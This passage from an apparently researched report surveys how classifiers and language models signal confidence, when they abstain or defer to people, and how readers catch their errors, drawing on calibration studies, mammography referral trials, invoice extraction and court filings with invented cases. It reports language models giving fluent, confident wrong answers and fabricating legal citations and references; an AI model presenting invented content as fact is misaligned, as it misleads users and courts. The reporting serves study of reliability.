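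The new answer still contains a falsehood only if its highest-scoring false claim is above the cut-off. The chance of this is at most 10%, by the ranking argument for prediction sets, if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, and a new biography has ten claims with scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The system deletes the last four, or 40% of the content. If two of those were false, it has also deleted two true and useful claims. With a target of 80%, the cut-off would be the 80th smallest value. If that were 0.4, the system would delete only two claims, or 20%, but up to a fifth of such biographies would still contain a false claim.

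The loss can be large because one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. For a biography with 20 independent claims to be free of errors 90% of the time, each claim must be true about 99.5% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto nevertheless report keeping most of the original output with correctness guarantees of 80% to 90% on biographies, factual questions and maths problems.

The result depends on how well the claim scores separate true claims from false ones. If ten of the 99 labelled answers contain a false claim that all the repeated answers support, the cut-off is 1.0 and the system deletes everything. The guarantee would still hold, because an empty answer contains no falsehoods. Misconceptions that a model repeats every time, which semantic entropy can't detect, could cause this.

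### Wider sets and rules for abstaining

The same approach can produce a set of possible answers. For a multiple-choice question about a diagnosis, a language model works like any other classifier, and the set contains each option whose probability passes the cut-off. When the model names a diagnosis in its own words, a system can sample many replies, group them by meaning and keep every diagnosis that comes up often enough.

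But sampling can only find diagnoses that the model proposes. If the samples miss the true diagnosis in 15% of the labelled cases, no cut-off can produce sets that contain it 90% of the time. A classifier can avoid this problem by listing all its categories, but nobody can list every possible free-text reply. The system's designers would have to lower the target or have a doctor handle such cases.

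A third use is to decide when the model should abstain. The engineer scores each answer, perhaps by the agreement among samples, and uses labelled questions to choose the score below which the model abstains. A limit on errors across all questions can still allow a high error rate among the answers that users see, as with the clinic that accepted only sets with a single diagnosis. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure instead limits the error rate among the accepted answers, and it works for language models as well as classifiers.

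### What open-ended use may lack

All these guarantees need answers that someone can check. A date or a diagnosis can be checked, but much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as career advice or comments on a draft, has no agreed answer. Training with the Brier score also needs checkable answers, since the reward depends on whether the answer was correct. Confessions need them least, because OpenAI trained them without knowing whether the model had really complied and relied on a grader to judge the model's account.

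The guarantees also need labelled examples, which take more work to produce for long texts. A doctor can label 1,000 scans with 1,000 judgements, but labelling 1,000 biographies of 20 claims each takes 20,000 judgements, many of which require a search. Using another language model as the checker reduces this work, but the guarantee then covers agreement with that model rather than whether the claims are true.

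Finally, new questions must resemble the labelled ones. A hospital may see similar scans from month to month, but a general chatbot's users can switch from history to tax law within one conversation. Training doesn't formally require this similarity, but the rise in ECE from 3% to 21% on unfamiliar tasks suggests that training depends on it in practice.

### How the results compare with classifiers

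On familiar questions, rewarding honest confidence restores calibration almost to the level of a good classifier. Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 3%, not far from the 1% to 2% that Guo and colleagues' image networks reached with temperature scaling. Confidence was less effective at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 69%, compared with 93% for Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier of small photographs, although the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

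Both kinds of model get worse on unfamiliar data. The language model's ECE of 21% is well above the 7% median for distorted ImageNet photographs after temperature scaling. The language model had the harder test, because moving from questions about paragraphs to school maths is a bigger change than blurring a photograph, but users often make such changes.

External guarantees for classifiers and language models rest on the same mathematics but differ in how low an error rate they can ensure without discarding too much output. Geifman and El-Yaniv limited an image classifier's error rate to 2%, but it then accepted only 26% of photographs when it had to name a single category. Mohri and Hashimoto met targets that allow 10% to 20% of a language model's answers to contain a falsehood, even after deletions. Part of the gap comes from judging a whole text instead of a single label, so a developer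 can narrow it by giving the language model a task closer to a classifier's, such as extracting one diagnosis from each letter in a steady stream of hospital correspondence.

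## Experiments on how people read a model's confidence

In the example that introduced Chow's rule, the doctor who reviewed the doubtful cases was always right. Real readers may ignore a confidence score, misread it, or have no more information about the case than the model has.

### A confidence score beside a prediction

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 paid online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more. For each case, they made their own prediction, received help from a classifier and then chose which prediction to submit. Half of them also saw the classifier's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the classifier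 75%.

Workers who didn't see the classifier's confidence scores adopted its predictions about equally often whatever its confidence. Workers who saw the scores adopted its predictions more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of workers who didn't see the scores.

A confidence score can improve the combined accuracy of a person and a model only if the person is more accurate than the model on its low-confidence cases. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the high-confidence half of its cases and 60% of the low-confidence half, or 75% overall. If a person who is right 80% of the time takes over the low-confidence half, the total rises to 85%. If the person is right only 55% of the time, it falls to 72.5%. Zhang and colleagues' workers were less accurate than the classifier at every level of confidence, so no rule based on the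 score alone could have beaten always accepting its prediction. The study had only nine workers for each combination of conditions.

In a second experiment, nine other workers saw a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. The chart had no detectable effect on trust or accuracy. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that help from an AI made people slightly more confident in their decisions, but it likewise found no evidence that explanations added anything.

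Joint accuracy can rise even when people don't use the signal well. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which people were right 51% of the time and the classifier 87%. Every kind of added information made people accept more of the classifier's predictions, both right and wrong. Accuracy rose simply because the classifier was much better than they were.

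Later experiments have had mixed results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several in which showing a model's uncertainty helped people identify unreliable advice. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites others in which the effect depended on the user's background, the task and the display.

### What readers infer from an explanation

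People using a language model usually see no confidence score and have to judge from the text whether an answer is reliable. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' judgements with the model's confidence. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini on trivia. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option or, for trivia, as P(True). The model then wrote an explanation of its answer, and a reader estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The 301 participants were paid US residents, and each saw 40 questions.

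In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the model had been told to write as if it were unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which this wording matched the model's actual confidence.

| | Model's own score | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
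| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| AUROC, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% | 69% |
| ECE, GPT-3.5 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| ECE, PaLM 2 | 15% | 29% | 23% |
| ECE, GPT-4o mini | 14% | 17% | 11% |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models had a usable signal of which answers were right, but the explanations didn't convey it. On exam questions, people who rated their knowledge of the topic highly did no better than the rest.

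The gap in calibration is less certain than the gap in discrimination, because it was small for GPT-4o mini and depends on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the experiment's trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. A reader who expected it to be right 80% of the time would have been overconfident in the experiment but not on the larger set.

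Matching the wording to the model's confidence recovered part of the signal. The figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the boundaries between the three wordings to get the best result on the same data. Across all the boundaries they tried, readers' AUROC for GPT-3.5 averaged 65%, still above the 59% for ordinary explanations.

Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better judges. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34, while a third version only stated the answer and how sure the model was. Confidence rose with length, but across the three models the AUROC was 54% for long explanations and 57% for bare statements, with no reliable difference between them. (Both figures are low because they include estimates where the wording did not match the model's confidence.)

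Matched wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but again this did not lead them to better answers. On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 paid US participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but it seems…"). The table gives the estimates from the researchers' statistical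 models.

| | No AI | Answers without hedges | General hedge | First-person hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

The first-person hedge reduced agreement by six points and raised accuracy by nine. The general hedge had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw the first-person hedge still did much worse than people who had no AI.

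Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was right. Part of the benefit seems to have come from general caution. When the AI was wrong, participants in the first-person group answered correctly 52% of the time if its answer had a hedge and 44% if it did not, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. Hedges might help more if they appeared mainly on wrong answers.

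The AI's low accuracy also makes it look worse than a real product would. By a rough calculation from the table, people would be better off with unhedged answers than with no AI if the system were right more than about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, it would need to be right more than about 58% of the time. This assumes that people would react the same way to a more accurate system.

The exact wording of a model's confidence strongly affects how much people rely on its answer. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "With high certainty it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

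### From early chatbots to 2026

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked whether errors become harder to catch as models improve. They compared 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They classified each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, and had people judge whether outputs were right.

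Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers instead. People frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions, and at every level of difficulty the models made errors that people failed to spot. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that supervision by users is not the solution.

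The finding about avoidance no longer holds for every leading model, since some models that now top AA-Omniscience decline most of the questions they can't answer. But two experiments from 2026 suggest that people still overlook the remaining errors.

Villavicencio and colleagues repeated much of Kim and colleagues' design with 192 paid participants who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Participants answered eight medical questions with the help of answers written by GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. The screen also showed links and a Google search panel. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, or the answer with its less probable words shaded red.

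None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without uncertainty information and between 62% and 65% with it. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Token probabilities partly reflect the choice of wording, so a false statement with little red in it may have looked reassuring. Participants seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking, since with it they clicked on links for 32% of questions instead of 56% and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%.

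These results don't refute Kim and colleagues. The researchers designed the experiment, with 48 people per group, to detect a doubling of the odds of a correct answer, but Kim and colleagues' first-person hedge had raised those odds by only about half. The uncertainty information was also no better than current methods typically produce, and GPT-4o mini is often overconfident when it is wrong.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a browser extension to record which pages people visited. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot with either a warm or a neutral style answered half of the questions correctly. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, and whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted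 chatbots. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's.

These experiments all use short factual questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of longer tasks, in which 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a model that researchers had given plausible misinformation. Participants who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs and started without first understanding the task, while those who relied least on it read the task carefully. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of 2026, so it is still unknown how well people catch those models' errors.

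### In what sense generated errors are less visible

Although a classifier's wrong label looks just like a right one, the person reading it usually also has the photograph or the patient's record and can form an independent opinion. A language model's reader often has only the question and the answer, and the answer comes with reasons to believe it. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, explanations of wrong answers were nearly as convincing as those of right ones. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without improving their judgement. Fluent writing may have the same effect, but the experiment did not test it. None of these experiments directly compares how often people miss classifiers' errors with how often they miss language models' errors, so the claim that language models' errors are harder to notice rests on this reasoning and on separate studies.

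People can detect these errors, though. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without AI correctly answered 65% of the questions that the AI got wrong, nearly twice the share for people who saw its answers without hedges. Both groups had access to the information, but people who saw the confident answers missed the errors mainly because they no longer had a reason to look. They drew on their own internet search for 19% of their answers, compared with 93% for people without AI.

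Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, who had search tools on the screen, could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. When shown no uncertainty information, they agreed with 82% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. Some became suspicious because a link in the answer was broken. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and people who consulted a second AI were more accurate overall. Using traditional web search did not predict higher accuracy. These are correlations, since people chose what to consult.

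Experts might catch even more errors. A cardiologist may recognise an impossible dose without looking it up, and a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, though a later section describes some lawyers who didn't check. These experiments don't show how many errors experts would catch, because they mostly recruited people without expert knowledge, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded medical workers.

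Even a reader who understood the model's confidence perfectly would be limited by how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers.

### Do raters teach models to sound sure?

Many developers have human raters choose between replies and reward the model for producing the kind they choose. If raters prefer replies that sound sure, this training could widen the gap between the confidence a model's scores indicate and the confidence its text conveys. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as one cause of the gap they measured and cite evidence that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations.

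Some of the experiments fit this hypothesis. Readers believed longer explanations more, and Kim and colleagues' participants were less willing to use a system that hedged in the first person (2.91 on a five-point scale) than one that didn't hedge (3.25). A rater who found the hedging system "very non-committal", as one participant did, would choose the reply without the hedge. But readers may believe a reply without preferring it in a comparison, and professional raters may have time to check.

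Steyvers and colleagues also offer an explanation for overconfident text that doesn't involve raters. Once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. Their own procedure would encourage this, because it gave the model its answer and asked for an explanation. Huang and colleagues measured a rise in confidence after post-training, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because post-training includes several methods and they measured token probability, not how sure the text sounds. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same replies, one using preferences from ordinary raters and the other using preferences from raters who knew which replies were correct, and then compare how often each copy sounds sure when it is wrong. Until someone runs this test, the claim that raters' preferences make models' text overconfident is plausible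 but unproven.

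## Referral and undetected errors in deployed systems

The people in those experiments answered questions that researchers had chosen and already knew the answers to. Hospitals, companies and courts use the same kinds of system on cases whose answers nobody knows yet. For classifiers, some of the best evidence comes from breast screening, because screening programmes confirm cancers by biopsy and see most women again about two years later.

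### Breast scans decided by software

In the German screening programme, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, and a consensus conference discusses the suspicious ones. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a neural network taking over part of one radiologist's work. The network gives each scan a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show cancer. Below a lower threshold, the network files the scan as normal. Above an upper threshold, it flags the scan as suspicious, so that a cancer the radiologist misses may still be caught. The radiologist decides the scans in between without seeing the network's output.

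The simulation used the decisions radiologists recorded at the time. The table gives results from two screening sites that supplied no training data, with 2,793 cancers and about 80,000 normal scans. The first column is the share of cancers that one reader would have found, out of those that two radiologists found together.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared | Scans correctly filed as normal by software |
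|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, fewest scans filed | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, most scans filed | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The software alone was worse than the average radiologist, but at the main setting the two together were better than either alone. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, and 60 of them have a cancer that two readers would find. One radiologist working alone would find about 52 of the cancers and raise about 660 false alarms. With referral, the radiologist and software together would find about 54 and raise about 570 false alarms, and the radiologist would have about 6,300 fewer scans to read.

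Referral helps because the software's score is most reliable at the extremes. Its AUROC was 98.2% on the scans it decided and 95.1% on all scans. Leibig and colleagues chose the thresholds on data from six other sites, and the gains carried over to the two new sites. The share of cancers detected did not fall significantly for any subgroup they examined, such as women with dense breasts. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, abstention sometimes affected groups less evenly.

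The simulation included only cancers that screening had found, so it can't show what the software would do with cancers that both radiologists missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every automatic report and every warning. Vara, a company that develops screening software, funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

Leibig and colleagues' thresholds depend only on the software's score. CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind, also accounts for how accurate the clinicians are. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC learns from past cases the scores at which an existing classifier has been more accurate than the clinicians, and it defers to the clinicians at all other scores. This addresses the problem in Zhang and colleagues' experiment,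 where the people were less accurate than the classifier even on its low-confidence cases. In another retrospective simulation, using British mammograms, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false alarms than two readers with arbitration while missing no more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' work by 66%.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied software with Leibig and colleagues' two-threshold design in use in Germany. With the software, the cancer detection rate was about 18% higher, and the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer was about 20% higher. But the radiologists could choose when to use it, so part of these differences may come from which scans they used it for.

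### A randomised trial that sorts by risk

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to reading with the help of software, which scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also gave the radiologists decision support.

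The trial's first analysis covered 80,033 women. It found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports stronger later results: 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading for radiologists.

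The latest results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds in women whose last scan seemed clear. The group screened with the software had 12% fewer (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). This reduction was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that the software made the rate no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

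The software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Without the software, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening round, or perhaps never. The position paper takes the view that they would have been found later, because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI is strong evidence that a classifier's score can direct doctors' attention well. It is weaker evidence for abstention, because the software never decided a scan on its own and its score measured the risk of cancer, not confidence in a prediction. For example, a scan that almost certainly shows cancer gets a high risk score but also allows a confident prediction. Leibig and colleagues' software would flag that scan automatically, while in MASAI it went to two radiologists.

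In practice the two ways of sorting overlap a good deal because cancer is rare. A 44% reduction in reading implies that roughly 12% of scans had two readers. Even if every cancer found had a score of 10, only about one in 19 of the scans with two readers would have shown cancer. "Normal" was therefore still the more likely answer for most of them, but it was less certain for them than for the other scans.

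### Invoices that software reads

Basware, a Finnish company, sells software that extracts information from invoices. Six image models locate five important fields, such as the invoice number, the tax and the total. If the system is confident enough about all five, it processes the invoice automatically. Otherwise a person inspects it.

Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023), in *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, built a better confidence score for this system without changing the system itself. Their method has three stages:

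1. For each field, a small network compares where the six models located the information.
2. A second classifier combines the results for all five fields with other measures of agreement, and predicts whether the whole invoice is correct.
3. A fitted curve turns this prediction into a calibrated probability.

On about 24,000 invoices held out from training, the AUROC rose from 79.5% with the old score to 91.1%. At the precision Basware already required, the share of invoices processed automatically would rise from 65.6% to 73.2%. The share that people have to inspect would fall by more than a fifth, from 34.4% to 26.8%.

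Calibration probably contributed little to this gain, although the paper's title credits calibrated scores. The curve in the last stage changes the scores but normally not their order, so the extra coverage must come from better discrimination in the first two stages. Kivimäki and colleagues value calibration for making the threshold easier to set and the system easier to monitor.

The test of the new score was easier than real use would be, because the sample contained only single-page invoices with a known layout. However, people had entered the reference values and sometimes made mistakes, so some of the system's confident answers counted as errors may have been correct.

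### Why referral works for these tasks

A scan is normal or suspicious, and an invoice is read correctly or not, so a single number can describe the system's confidence in its whole output. The correct answer also becomes known in enough cases to set a threshold and check it later. Biopsies confirm cancers, and Leibig and colleagues counted a scan as normal only if the woman's later screening supported that result. Each organisation also already employs someone who can review the doubtful cases and usually knows more about them than the software does.

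If software wrongly files a scan as normal, the programme may not learn of the mistake until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next scan. A new scanner that distorted the software's scores could therefore cause errors for months before anyone noticed, unless doctors also checked a random sample of the scans filed as normal.

### Court filings with invented cases

Most of the evidence about deployed language models consists of errors that someone happened to catch, usually with no record of how many answers were right or how confident the model was.

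The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, and the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents because they had only a limited subscription to a legal research service. Their reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*, and the invented decisions contained quotations and internal citations.

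The airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations. The claimant's lawyers defended them, then submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had generated these too, and they contained more false citations. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them mainly for failing to check the citations and for defending them after there was reason to doubt them.

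Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. He had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The exceptions are a few cases in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

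Professionals miss these errors too, even when several of them handle a document:

- Britain's Crown Prosecution Service cited two non-existent cases when it opposed an extradition appeal. Rowe, in *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*, reports that the reviewing lawyer had not checked them properly. A junior barrister then copied them into a second document, and nobody noticed when the court considered whether to allow the appeal, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026).
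- Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, had a rule that its lawyers must verify anything AI produces. An opposing firm still found an invented case and misquoted law in one of its filings, as Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports.
- A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order with an invented precedent and statements from people who did not exist, after a law clerk had used AI. In October 2026, an appeals court took the case away from the judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

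A citation resembles a classifier's output in that it can be checked. The case either exists or it doesn't, anyone with access to court records can find out, and a lawyer is available to do it. But the lawyers had no signal of which citations were doubtful, so they would have had to check every one.

### Why the count is not an error rate

Charlotin doubts that there are many cases, all things considered. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to lawyers, compares an earlier count of about 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000.

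This figure is a very poor measure of how often the models err. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, as Clio acknowledges, and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. It also divides by all lawsuits, although nobody knows how many involved AI. Lawyers who check their drafts remove some errors before filing, so even a perfect count would depend on the lawyers' checking as well as the models' accuracy.

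UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and others that tested AI tools for legal research directly. The tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, although they looked up documents before answering. These are true error rates because the researchers checked the answers to a fixed set of questions, but they apply only to those questions and tools. Estimating how many invented cases reach the courts would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings.

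The trend is also hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models, but he often learns of cases late. His database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, while the quarterly figures imply only about 700 new cases in that period. The rest must have been older cases, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

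The errors may also be getting harder to catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. A search for the case's name won't expose these, because the case is real.

British records have the same limits. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) has 100 entries, but some are suspected or disputed errors, and he warns that his figures don't show which groups err most often. He also thinks many cases are missing because lower courts often don't publish their decisions, as the Swedish news report *Åklagare hänvisade till påhittad dom* (Realtid) explains.

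### News answers and invented references

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants about the news and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. The assistants declined to answer only about 0.5% of the questions.

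The journalists asked the questions to check the answers, so these were not errors that someone had previously overlooked. Since they assessed every answer, the 45% is a rate and not just a count of detected errors. But it combines false statements with poor sourcing, and it applies to the questions they chose and to free versions of the assistants from mid-2025. It doesn't measure how many errors ordinary readers encounter or notice.

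In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, reported finding about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero's software flagged references that it could not match to a real publication, and people then checked them. The researchers who wrote the papers had missed the invented references, and so had the several reviewers who assessed each paper.

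GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers and confirmed an invented reference in about 1% of them. This is not the models' error rate, because nobody knows how many authors used a model to write their references or how many false ones they removed. The check also doesn't detect real papers cited for claims they don't make.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay these duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The declared accuracy describes the system as a whole, and the Act does not explicitly require a confidence score for each output. Such a score could, however, help providers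 meet their duties to help users interpret the output and to make human oversight possible. A general chatbot that a lawyer uses to look for precedents would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.
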